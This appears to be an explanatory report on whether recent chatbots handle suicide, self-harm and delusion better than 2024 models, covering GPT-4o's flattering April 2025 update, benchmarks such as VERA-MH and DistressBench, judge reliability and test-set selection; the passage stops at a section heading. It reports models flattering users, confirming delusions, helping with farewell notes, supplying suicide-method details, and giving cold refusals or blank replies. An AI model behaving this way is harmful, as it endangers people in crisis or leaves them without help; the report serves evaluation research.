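# Are recent chatbot models safer than those of two years earlier in handling self-harm and delusion?

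## The models and the conversations being compared

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer typed messages in ordinary language. Some people turn to them in a crisis, writing that they want to die or describing a discovery that nobody around them will believe. In 2025, journalists and plaintiffs blamed chatbot replies for making such crises worse. Developers have since replaced their models several times, and they say the newer ones respond better. Checking that claim requires choosing which models to compare and which conversations to compare them on.

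### Models, versions and apps

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write a plausible next reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company then trains the model further, first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, each reply receives a set of scores, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. A developer can redo these later stages at any time and release the result under the same name. Each fixed release is a model version. Two versions with the same name can treat a distressed person quite differently, because a model acquires its manner in the later stages.

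Software developers and most researchers use a model through an API, an interface that lets them choose a version by date. The public uses a consumer app, which adds hidden instructions, filters, memory of past chats and crisis banners, so the same model may respond differently there.

GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT in late 2024, had several versions under the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page for developers lists three, dated 13 May, 6 August and 20 November 2024. A researcher who types only "gpt-4o" gets the August one. The model in ChatGPT also kept changing, and by May 2025 OpenAI counted five major updates since launch. OpenAI wrote in its *Model Release Notes* for 12 August 2024 that users tended to prefer the new version, but that it could not yet spell out how the responses differed.

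Another API name, chatgpt-4o-latest, pointed to whatever version ChatGPT was using. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company removed this name on 17 February 2026. No dated version of the text model comes from 2025, so anyone who has tested "GPT-4o" through the ordinary API since then has tested a version from 2024, which may not be the version that made the news.

GPT-5 also changed after OpenAI launched it in August 2025. On 3 October the company updated GPT-5 Instant, the faster of its variants, to recognise distress and point people to crisis services. The name "GPT-5" therefore referred to models in September and November that differed in how they handled distress.

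### The two ends of the comparison

The 2024 models are the August and November versions of GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (two releases under the same name, from June and October) and Google's Gemini 1.5 models.

The 2026 side of the comparison is harder to pin down because it is so recent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents two models, Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026) reports that on 24 November the company released another version of Sol, tuned for everyday conversation in ChatGPT's Chat tab. A person in distress would be most likely to talk to this version, which was less than two weeks old at the start of December. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that on the same day as the release, the company changed the model behind "chat-latest", an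 API name that tracks ChatGPT and whose underlying model OpenAI expects to keep changing.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and only Fable is open to all users (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 9 November). Google released Gemini 4 Argon first to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Two weeks later, it announced the model for subscribers to the paid Pro and Ultra plans (Google, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app*). Someone using Gemini for free that autumn may well have been talking to an older model.

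The largest independent comparison does not include any of these models. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published it on 31 August 2026, and it covers 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. Applying its findings to GPT-6.2, Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 means extrapolating by a few months. That is probably a modest step, but in the April 2025 episode described below, a single update made a model worse.

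Such a comparison will soon be difficult to repeat. *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum that reproduces an email from the company, gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the original May 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's current schedule ends API access to the first GPT-5 version on 11 December 2026 and to the August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. After these dates, some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity, but everyone else will have to work from saved transcripts.

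### The conversations at issue

Clinicians treat the following as separate problems, though one person can have several at once.

- **Suicidal thoughts** range from a passive wish not to wake up, through thinking about killing oneself, to having a plan and meaning to carry it out.
- **Self-harm** here means deliberately injuring oneself without intending to die, often to get relief from unbearable feelings. It raises the risk of suicide later.
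- **An isolated delusion** is a false belief that a person holds with complete conviction against all evidence, while the rest of their thinking and daily life stays fairly intact. Someone may hold down a job and be certain that a neighbour is poisoning them.
- **Psychosis** is a broader loss of contact with reality. It can bring delusions, hallucinations such as voices, and speech that others cannot follow.
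- **Mania** is a stretch of days or weeks of abnormally high or irritable mood, with great energy, little sleep, racing thoughts and grand plans. People in this state may spend their savings or quit their jobs, and severe mania can include psychosis.

Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* summarises an audit in *Nature Medicine* that put nine chatbots through 810 simulated conversations. The researchers built 30 user profiles by combining each of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, obsessive-compulsive disorder, mania and insecure attachment) with each of six things a user might want from the conversation. Worrying replies were most common with simulated psychosis and mania, and least common with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

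Length and agreeableness make each of these conversations more dangerous because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Once it has agreed that a neighbour is suspicious, that agreement is part of the input for its next answer. Memory can carry the pattern from one chat to another. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

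A chatbot's constant sympathy can turn into agreement with a suicidal person that things are hopeless, and its availability at all hours can lead them to rely on it instead of a friend who might have called for help. Self-harm can come to look like an ordinary way of coping if nobody questions it. When a user describes a delusion, a friend would get bored or argue, but an agreeable chatbot adds details, names the theory, and suggests whom to warn. In psychosis, the user may come to believe the chatbot is a spirit or a secret messenger. In mania, the chatbot may match the user's excitement and help draft a resignation letter. All of this can happen even if the chatbot did not cause the illness, because it removes some of the resistance that other people would have offered.

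### GPT-4o and the April 2025 update

The technical name for this agreeableness is sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. Sycophancy became a public issue in the last week of April 2025.

On 24 and 25 April OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week at the time. In the release notes, OpenAI promised a model that was more proactive and better at steering conversations to productive outcomes. Users found that it praised almost anything. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports of it supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI changed the app's hidden instructions late on Sunday 27 April, began restoring the previous version on Monday, and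 finished about a day later.

OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour replies that agree with the user. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main score that had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's account of its checks before launch suggests that a model can pass the tests its developer has thought of and still be unsafe for someone with a delusion. The company was already testing its models' answers to questions about suicide and health, but no launch test measured sycophancy. Automated evaluations of the new version generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it on the basis of the favourable results, a decision it later called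 wrong.

NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, claiming that ChatGPT had validated his thoughts of self-harm. Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the flattering update was released, so that update cannot explain his case. A year later Axios' *Study*, a news report on the Transluce evaluation, mentioned several lawsuits over suicides, filed against OpenAI, Google and others, and a suit by the state of Florida against OpenAI.

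GPT-4o remained available for most of a year after the scandal. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, then brought it back for paying subscribers after loud protest. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) noted that some users had grown attached to its people-pleasing style. OpenAI (2026) set the final retirement for 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. Business and university customers kept it in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

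| Date | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Dated text version in the API |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First release | 13 May 2024 |
| August 2024 | Update that users tended to prefer | 6 August 2024 |
| 20 November 2024 | More natural writing | 20 November 2024 |
| 29 January 2025 | Newer training data, more emoji | None |
| 27 March 2025 | More "intuitive" and collaborative | None |
| 24–25 April 2025 | Flattering update, withdrawn from 28 April | None |
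| August 2025 | Removal, then return for paying users | None |
| 13 February 2026 | Retirement | 2024 versions stay available |

### Why the starting year matters

Most of the behaviour that made GPT-4o notorious comes from the first months of 2025. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version that April, it restored the previous version, which was also from 2025, since the last earlier update in the release notes is dated 27 March.

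The measured improvement can therefore depend on the baseline year. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer's model reinforced delusions in 40% of test conversations in late 2024, 70% in spring 2025 and 20% in late 2026. The improvement is 50 percentage points since 2025 but only 20 since 2024, because 30 of those 50 points reverse the earlier rise. If the 2024 versions were already as bad as the 2025 ones, the choice of year would hardly matter. Only a test of the 2024 versions can show which is true.

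Some studies combine models from different years in their baseline. Transluce reports how much less the newest models reinforce delusions and mania than GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The last two came out in 2025, so comparing newer models with them can show whether developers fixed the problems in 2025 models, but not whether a person in crisis is better off than in late 2024.

### How a test works

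Nearly all the evidence comes from tests in which researchers write a fixed set of prompts or conversations, called a test set, and give it to every model. In the simplest tests, each item is one message and the model answers once. In longer tests, the model exchanges messages over a number of turns with a simulated user, which is a second language model instructed to play, for example, a student who has stopped sleeping and believes he has solved physics.

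Clinicians may then judge the replies themselves, but when there are thousands of conversations, researchers usually use a judge model, a language model that checks each conversation against written criteria. People label a sample to check whether the model's judgments are reliable. The rate for each behaviour is the number of conversations in which the judge found it, divided by the total number of conversations. If a model confirmed a delusion in 130 conversations out of 650, its rate is 20%.

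Transluce's evaluation used 157 simulated users, many of them deliberately difficult cases, in more than 50,000 conversations. Automated judges looked for 14 behaviours that the organisation had defined with over 30 clinical experts. If the conversations were spread evenly, each model variant had about 650, or four with each simulated user. Each case needs repeating because a model can answer the same message differently each time. With 650 independent conversations, a measured rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about three points in either direction. The real margin is wider because conversations with the same simulated user resemble one another. A gap of two or three points between an old model and a new one could therefore easily be due to chance, but a gap of forty could not.

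The conversations are short. Transluce's averaged about 20 messages, counting both sides, and the audit in *Nature Medicine* stopped at ten turns. A user who talks to a chatbot every night for months builds up a far longer history.

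## What counts as a safer response, and how it is judged

Someone has to define failure before a judge model can count failures. Encouraging suicide is the obvious kind, but a reply that doesn't encourage it can still leave a person in danger, and so can one that drives them away.

### Four ways a reply can fail

- A harmful act is a reply that does something dangerous, such as endorsing suicide, giving information about methods or confirming a delusion.
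- An omission leaves out something the person needed, such as a direct question about suicidal thoughts or a way to reach human help.
- Missed risk means that the reply treats a person in danger as if nothing were wrong.
- Needless refusal or coldness covers replies that turn away a harmless request, lecture the user or answer distress with a script.

A chatbot that misses the risk in a message will usually also leave out needed information, such as a crisis line, because it treats the message as ordinary. But a chatbot can also recognize the danger and still omit that information, and better detection will not fix this.

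VERA-MH, a suicide-risk test from the mental-health company Spring Health, scores most of these failures separately. In *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), the tested chatbot talks to 100 simulated users, 90 of them at low, medium or high risk of suicide and ten at none. A judge model then answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, and rates whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the person to human care, kept the conversation supportive and respected the limits of an AI. A chatbot gets the lowest rating, "high potential for harm", if it supplies dangerous information or if it never asks whether the person is thinking of suicide. A VERA-MH rate of "harmful" behaviour therefore includes omissions, and will look worse than a rate based only on harmful acts.

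A developer can reduce one kind of failure while increasing another. Training a model to avoid all discussion of death will prevent some harmful acts but also turn away grieving people. The invented figures below give failures per 100 conversations for an older and a newer model.

| Failure | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful act | 8 | 2 |
| Omission | 30 | 40 |
| Missed risk | 10 | 8 |
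| Needless refusal or coldness | 5 | 20 |

The older model had 8 harmful acts and 45 other failures, and the newer one had 2 and 68. If every failure counts the same, the older model looks safer, scoring 53 to the newer one's 70 (lower is safer). If a harmful act counts ten times as much as any other failure, the newer model looks safer, scoring 88 to the older one's 125. The two tie when a harmful act counts about 3.8 times as much. Testing cannot settle whether a harmful act is as bad as three cold replies or ten, so researchers who publish only a combined score make that judgment for their readers.

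Rankings of real models also depend on the criterion. The company Mpathic tested six models on conversations about suicide. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on safety and helpfulness combined, while GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied how different harms go together. Their paper, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, is the preprint of the 810-conversation audit that later appeared in *Nature Medicine*, and their method is called SIM-VAIL. A judge model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 scales, including flattery, stigma, enabling self-harm and playing down symptoms. One common factor accounted for 62.4% of the variation, so a conversation that went badly in one respect usually went badly in others. There was also a smaller trade-off.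 A second factor, accounting for 8.5%, separated conversations that fostered dependence and endless reassurance from those that involved stigma or harm to other people.

Weilnhammer and colleagues found newer chatbots safer than older ones on their overall measure of concerning behaviour. The exception was xAI's Grok, whose version 4 scored worst of the nine chatbots. These results are modest evidence about the period since 2024, because only GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 date from that year.

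### Hard cases

A request for a short story about a young man's last night alive might come from a novelist or from someone describing their own plans, so the right reply depends on the rest of the conversation. If the user wrote ten minutes earlier that they could not go on, writing the story without comment counts as two failures, because the model missed the risk and helped someone rehearse their death. Without any such sign, writing the story is fine and refusing is unnecessary. When the signs are mixed, the model can first ask how the user is doing, which a novelist can answer briefly.

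These cases are hard to score fairly because the researcher knows what the simulated user is hiding, while the tested model has only the text. Scores should therefore depend on whether the text contained signs that a careful reader would have caught. The test set should also include some users who are at no risk, as VERA-MH's does, because otherwise a model that refused every dark story would get a perfect score. Transluce found that newer models have improved in obvious crises but still sometimes struggle with creative writing about suicide.

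Helping a suicidal person write a farewell letter is harmful because of what it lets them do, even if the letter is gentle and contains no dangerous information. The letter may be one of the last things they want to prepare, and a judge that looked only for methods or encouragement would pass it. Axios lists farewell notes among the tasks that most models in Transluce's evaluation were too willing to help with. But people also write farewells when they emigrate, retire or are dying of cancer, so a model that has only the request to go on should ask about the occasion rather than refuse.

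Some replies give a hotline number and then do the dangerous task anyway. A scoring system that adds up points gives such a reply credit for the number, which partly offsets the penalty for the harmful act. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) scores each reply by the share of a weighted checklist that it satisfies. Clinicians gave the items weights from 1 to 20, and the weights in a typical checklist add up to 120. If a single item covers dangerous suggestions, a reply that makes one loses at most a sixth of the available score. VERA-MH handles this case better because it rates a chatbot under each heading by the worst thing it does there, and good behaviour under another heading cannot raise that rating.

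Religious beliefs may be the hardest to distinguish from delusions. Clinicians do not normally call a belief a delusion when the person's religious community shares it, so a user's statement that God has chosen her for a task is, by itself, little evidence of delusion. It would help to know whether people at her church find the belief strange, whether it began suddenly after nights without sleep, and whether the task could hurt anyone.

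Even trained people find delusion harder to label than distress. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, asked two raters with clinical psychology training to label messages from simulated users. The raters' labels matched the intended level of distress at 0.81 and the intended presence or absence of a delusion at 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

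Non-collusive empathy, an approach from psychiatry, does not require deciding whether a belief is a delusion. It means acknowledging what an experience is like for the person without agreeing that the belief is true, then turning to coping, safety and support. If a user says she has been chosen for a religious mission, a chatbot can write that feeling chosen must be overwhelming and ask how she has been sleeping. This reply avoids reinforcing her belief if she is becoming psychotic, and it avoids the insult of a blunt denial if her faith is ordinary.

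### Recognising distress and acting on it

In 2025 a prominent study still judged chatbots mainly by which questions they would answer. Ryan McBain of the research institute RAND and colleagues wrote 30 hypothetical questions about suicide. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions study finds*, 13 clinicians rated the risk of each question on a five-point scale. The team then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, collecting 9,000 replies. Ideally, a chatbot would answer low-risk questions directly and withhold direct answers to high-risk ones. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025) reports that the chatbots generally did well on the lowest- and highest-risk questions. This measure catches some harmful answers and needless refusals, but it doesn't distinguish a bare refusal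 of a high-risk question from a refusal that comes with help.

Mpathic's test came closer to a real conversation. Fifty licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The risk was sometimes explicit and sometimes only hinted at. Trained clinicians rather than judge models scored the replies, according to GeekWire. The models mostly handled explicit risk well, but almost all struggled with subtle signals. They did worse in a companion test on eating disorders, where a user may present a dangerous diet as discipline or fitness. One model supplied detailed information about suicide methods and reassured the user. Leading AI labs pay Mpathic to help improve their models in such conversations, so the company has a commercial interest in the subject.

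DistressBench, which the data company Scale AI published in October 2026, shows both whether a model misses hints of a crisis and what happens after it has recognised one. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, covering 23 kinds of distress from suicide planning to grief. Of these conversations, 299 have one user message and nearly all the others have three.

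Each conversation has its own checklist of about ten items. A Gemini model drafted most of the checklists from clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of those items and added many of their own. Rein and colleagues ran 25 models three times each. Three judge models voted on whether the last reply in each conversation met each item.

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, satisfied 88.4% of the weighted items and the median model 71.4%. The separate parts of the checklist differ much more:

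| What the checklist asks for | Median model | Best result by any model |
|---|---|---|
| No shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| No harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Pointing to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Steps that reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Stating that it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models did well when they had to refrain from something and worse when they had to take action. The last row deserves the least weight because the drafting template added a disclaimer item to every checklist, whether or not a clinician would have thought of one.

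Rein and colleagues then considered only the 36,337 conversations in which a model had met every item about recognising the crisis. In 12,824 of these (35.3%), the last reply missed at least one item about pointing the user to help. Nix (2026) reported the research for TIME in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, under a summary saying that chatbots frequently fail to refer users to resources.

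The 35.3% includes many conversations in which the model did refer the person to help. In a random sample of 200 of the conversations with a missed item, 94.5% offered some route to human help and 5.5% offered none at any point. A crisis line or an emergency service was named in 77%. The last reply offered no route in 18%, though most of those conversations had offered one earlier. Multiplying the 5.5% and the 18% by 35.3% suggests that models which had fully recognised a crisis offered no route to help in about 2% of conversations, and none in their last reply in about 6%. Most of the missed items were cases where the model gave generic advice and the clinician had wanted a particular service or safety step. Some were counted as missed because the scoring rule ignores a hotline number that the model gave two messages earlier.

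Not every miss is clearly a mistake. The researchers showed 22 of the models their own reply beside one that met the missed item and asked which was the better message to send. They then asked again with the item shown. Of the weight lost to missed items, 85% came from items that a model could apply correctly once it saw the wording, but for which it had not preferred the reply that met the item in the blind comparison. For items about pointing to help, the models defended the omission in their written explanations in 39.4% of cases. Whether a particular reply should include a hotline number is a clinical question, and the checklist treats one clinician's answer as correct.

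Longer replies met more items, which further complicates the ranking. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model. Adjusting statistically for length moves it from first place to seventh, though this probably overcorrects, since a reply that includes a safety plan needs more words. VERA-MH deducts marks for offering help in an overwhelming or indigestible way, so the same long reply could score higher on this test but lower on VERA-MH.

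DistressBench also found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned a blank final reply in 7.5% of attempts, an extreme form of coldness. The rate was 34.2% when the user was growing agitated and 13% in attempts involving psychosis, but only 0.8% in those involving suicide planning. The researchers used the model through an intermediary service and could not tell whose filter caused the blank replies. The consumer app may behave differently.

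The next version, Fable 5.1, returned far fewer blanks, and the overall score rose from 69.4% to 71.6%. But on the 668 conversations that both versions answered, the newer one scored lower, at 72.6% against 74.9%. Which version is safer depends on whether a blank counts as a failure. For someone in crisis it surely does, but then the gain comes from a filter and is little evidence of how well the model supports anyone.

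None of the 25 models is a 2024 release from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. DistressBench can therefore show where recent models are weak, but it cannot measure their progress since GPT-4o.

The gap between recognition and action is much wider in some models when a delusion is involved. Aquilina and colleagues drew on 40 reported cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions to build 30 simulated users, each with one of three kinds of belief: that an AI is sentient or godlike, that the user and an AI share a special emotional bond, or that the user has a spiritual mission. Each user had two versions, one with distress alone and one with the same distress plus the delusion. The researchers tested six models in a total of 4,200 conversations, each of which ran for 16 turns and moved from casual talk to thoughts of self-harm, suicide or harming others.

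When the researchers told the models to assess the user's distress before replying, the models rated it as moderate in at least 88% of the final, most dangerous turns, with or without a delusion. Their actions differed far more between the two cases. The small open model OLMo-3-7B directed the user towards help in 37.2% of those turns when there was no delusion, but in only 8.3% when there was one. Across the delusional conversations, the three smallest models confirmed the belief in 53–61% of turns, and the larger Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%.

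GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of turns and directed users to help more often when a delusion was present. Haiku was more dismissive of users' emotions, scoring 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.5. A test of delusion reinforcement alone would not have shown this difference. The difference is less certain, though, because the human raters agreed only weakly about what counts as dismissive.

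When the weaker models validated the user's feelings in a delusional conversation, 73–81% of those replies also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm. The more consistently a model had accepted the user's premises earlier on, the less often it intervened later. Telling the weaker models to check for delusional beliefs and plan a response reduced their confirmation of delusions, but telling them to assess distress first did not. Their checks for delusional beliefs were also unreliable. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns, and Llama-3.1-8B flagged delusions in 62% of the turns that had none.

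These results are fairly reassuring about delusion reinforcement for users of the large commercial chatbots, but much less so for users of companion apps that run on small open models. They come from simulated users with only three kinds of belief, which did not include persecution, perhaps the most familiar delusional theme.

Clinicians' ratings from VERA-MH support the same conclusion about suicide. Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had clinicians rate 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In 1.5% of ratings the chatbot had failed to flag a risk, and in 53.3% it had failed to ask whether the person was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe.

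### How far to trust the judges

All these rates depend on somebody's judgment, and clinicians do not always agree. Raw agreement can flatter them. Two people who tick "no" on nearly every item will agree most of the time without reading anything. Researchers therefore correct for chance, often with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

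For DistressBench, three clinicians each made 2,908 judgments about whether a reply met an item. Pairs of clinicians agreed 83.4% of the time on average. They would have agreed about 54% of the time by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.64. In the VERA-MH study, where three of six clinicians rated each conversation, a similar statistic was 0.77. OpenAI reports that the clinicians who graded its models agreed 71–77% of the time, but this figure is not corrected for chance, so it is not comparable with the 0.64 or the 0.77.

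Some disagreements were sharper than these averages suggest. The most common disagreement in the VERA-MH study (63 of 229) was between one clinician who chose "best practice" and another who chose "high potential for harm". When Rein and colleagues asked their clinicians to rate the overall safety of individual replies, agreement fell to 0.03, barely better than chance. Clinicians agree much more on whether a reply contains a crisis number than on whether it is safe.

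Judge models reproduce clinicians' answers to the narrower questions about as well as another clinician would. Bentley and colleagues found agreement of 0.77 to 0.82 between four judge models and the majority view of their clinicians. DistressBench's panel of three judge models reached agreement of 0.73 with individual clinicians. When its researchers replaced all three judges, the order of the 25 models barely changed, but the scores fell by 4.5 points on average. Scores are therefore hard to compare unless they come from the same judges.

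The SIM-VAIL preprint had weaker evidence for its scores. Scores from two judge models correlated at 0.9, but both models could make the same mistakes. The judges also separated curated good conversations from curated bad ones almost perfectly, but clear-cut examples are the easiest to separate. Only one psychiatrist, a member of the team, had checked the scores. The journal version, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, includes a validation study with a group of clinicians.

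A judge's mistakes distort the measured rate in a predictable way. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it correctly passes. Then:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Take a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95. These values are realistic. The four judges in the VERA-MH study caught between 77.4% and 84.9% of the ratings that clinicians had marked as highly harmful. One of them, GPT-4o, raised a false alarm on about 6% of the ratings that a clinician had considered milder. Now suppose that an older model really fails in 80% of conversations and a newer one in 5%:

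- Older model: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.65, or 65%
- Newer model: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0875, or 8.75%

When the same judge scores both the older and newer models, its errors multiply every difference between them by the same factor, sensitivity + specificity − 1. That factor is 0.75 here, so a true fall of 75 points appears as a fall of about 56. The errors make a real improvement look smaller, but they cannot make one appear where there is none.

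Low rates are harder to interpret. False alarms make up more than half of the newer model's 8.75%, and a model that never responded unsafely would still score 5%. If two recent models score 6% and 8%, the judge's errors can easily be larger than the difference between them.

The judge may also be better at catching one model's failures than another's. Bentley and colleagues found that when GPT-4o was the judge, its agreement with clinicians was 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o but only 0.71 on those with Gemini 3 Pro. Each figure is based on 30 conversations, but the clinicians had also been less consistent in practice rounds when a chatbot wrote longer replies that did several things at once.

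Suppose an older and a newer model both fail in 20% of conversations, but the older one fails bluntly and the newer one subtly. A judge that catches 80% of the blunt failures and 50% of the subtle ones, with the same specificity as before, will report failure rates of 20% for the older model and 14% for the newer. The six-point improvement comes entirely from the judge's errors. To rule this out, clinicians would have to grade a sample of replies from each model, and researchers would have to publish the judge's error rates for each.

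## How changing test sets distort comparisons over time

A model's score can change because of a judge's mistakes, but also because developers change their test cases, rules and settings, often between releases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compared two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations in which users showed signs of psychosis, mania or delusion. The 15 August 2025 version behaved as OpenAI wanted in 27% of them, and the 3 October version did so in 92%. But OpenAI had built the test around conversations that its models were handling badly, and that choice can produce a large rise without any gain in safety.

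### What a change in score can contain

When a score differs between two reports, up to six things may have changed:

- the model
- the test cases, which may be easier or harder than before
- the judge, which may have become stricter or stopped making a particular mistake
- the written policy that defines an acceptable reply, so that a reply which passed last year now fails
- the settings, such as how long the model reasons before it answers
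- the product, meaning the filters and hidden instructions around the model, which some tests include and others leave out

Users may be safer if a score improves because the model, its settings or the product changed, but not if it improves only because the test used new cases, a new judge or a new policy.

To separate the two kinds of change, a developer has to run the old model on the new test. The difference between the published scores then splits into two parts:

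new model on new test − old model on old test = (new model on new test − old model on new test) + (old model on new test − old model on old test)

The difference between two published scores can combine a change in the model with a change in the measurement. This happened in OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) reports a score of 0.920 for GPT-5.2 Instant on a self-harm test with simulated users, where 1 means that every reply complied with OpenAI's policy. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) reports 0.913 for GPT-5.5 Instant, which is only 0.007 lower. But the May card also reports a new score for GPT-5.2 Instant, 0.976, so the newer model scored 0.063 lower than GPT-5.2 Instant on the May test. Comparing the March score with the May score hides nearly all of that drop, because the change in measurement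 raised GPT-5.2 Instant's score by 0.056.

Even the second bracket can conceal a change of model, because OpenAI takes its comparison figures from the latest version of each older model.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both models should answer the same cases with the settings users get, and the same judge should score all the answers against the same version of the policy. The researcher should then compare the results case by case.

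The same failure totals can be strong or weak evidence of progress, depending on how many failures two models share. Suppose an older model fails 60 of 1,000 cases and a newer one fails 45. If they share 40 of those failures, the older model failed 20 cases that the newer one passed, and the newer one failed 5 that the older one passed. Two equally safe models would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.4% of the time, so this result is good evidence of progress. If the two models share no failures, the split is 60 to 45. Equally safe models would produce a split at least that uneven about 17% of the time, so this result is not good evidence of progress.

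Statisticians call this comparison a McNemar test. OpenAI used an exact version of it in May 2026 to mark statistically significant changes, but did not publish the number of cases or how often the models differed. Pairing also revealed the reversal in DistressBench, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Fable 5 overall but lower on the conversations that both had answered.

Rare failures need very large tests. If a model fails at a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

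p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 conversations without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.3%. To be confident that the rate was below 0.01%, a tester would need 30,000 conversations without a failure.

The perfect scores in OpenAI's tables are weaker evidence of safety than they appear, because the tests may be small. In May 2026, GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant both scored 1.000 on the simulated-user test for mental health. On a related test for emotional reliance, which means an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.995 and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.963, a drop OpenAI found not statistically significant. With roughly 160 independent cases, a drop of that size would be significant at the usual 5% threshold, so the test probably had fewer. If the mental-health test is about as small, a model with a perfect score could still have a true failure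 rate of about 2%.

Developers prefer difficult cases partly because they can detect an improvement with a smaller sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 4,700 conversations with each model. Detecting a fall from 30% to 15% takes only about 120. The quickest way to find cases with a 30% failure rate is to collect those that an existing model has already failed.

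### Cases chosen because a model failed them

Suppose Model A and Model B each fail 10% of 10,000 cases, and their failures are independent. If the developer builds a test set from the 1,000 cases that A failed, A's recorded score on that set is 0%. B fails about 100 of those cases, so it scores about 90%. A chart of the two scores would show a large improvement, even though the models are equally safe on the full 10,000 cases. The new test set leaves out B's other 900 or so failures, which are all on cases that A passed. If the developer had used B's failures instead, A would have looked better by the same margin.

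Real models share some weaknesses, which reduces the distortion. If B also fails half of the cases that A failed, it scores 50% instead of 90%.

Running A again reduces the distortion further, because some of A's recorded failures happened by chance, and A will pass those cases on a second attempt. A rerun of GPT-4o on real delusional conversations, described later in this report, shows this kind of selection. Rerunning A cannot remove the part of the gap that comes from weaknesses specific to A, because A will keep failing those cases while B passes them.

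A fairer test set would include the cases that either model failed. In the example, A and B share about 100 failures, so the combined set has about 1,900 cases. Each model fails 1,000 of them and scores 47%, which correctly shows a tie. Clinicians can also write cases without looking at any model's replies.

A test set built from an earlier model's failures can show whether the developer has fixed the problems it knew about. It cannot show that the new model is safer overall, because the new model may have problems that the set does not test for.

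### How much of OpenAI's 65 points is selection

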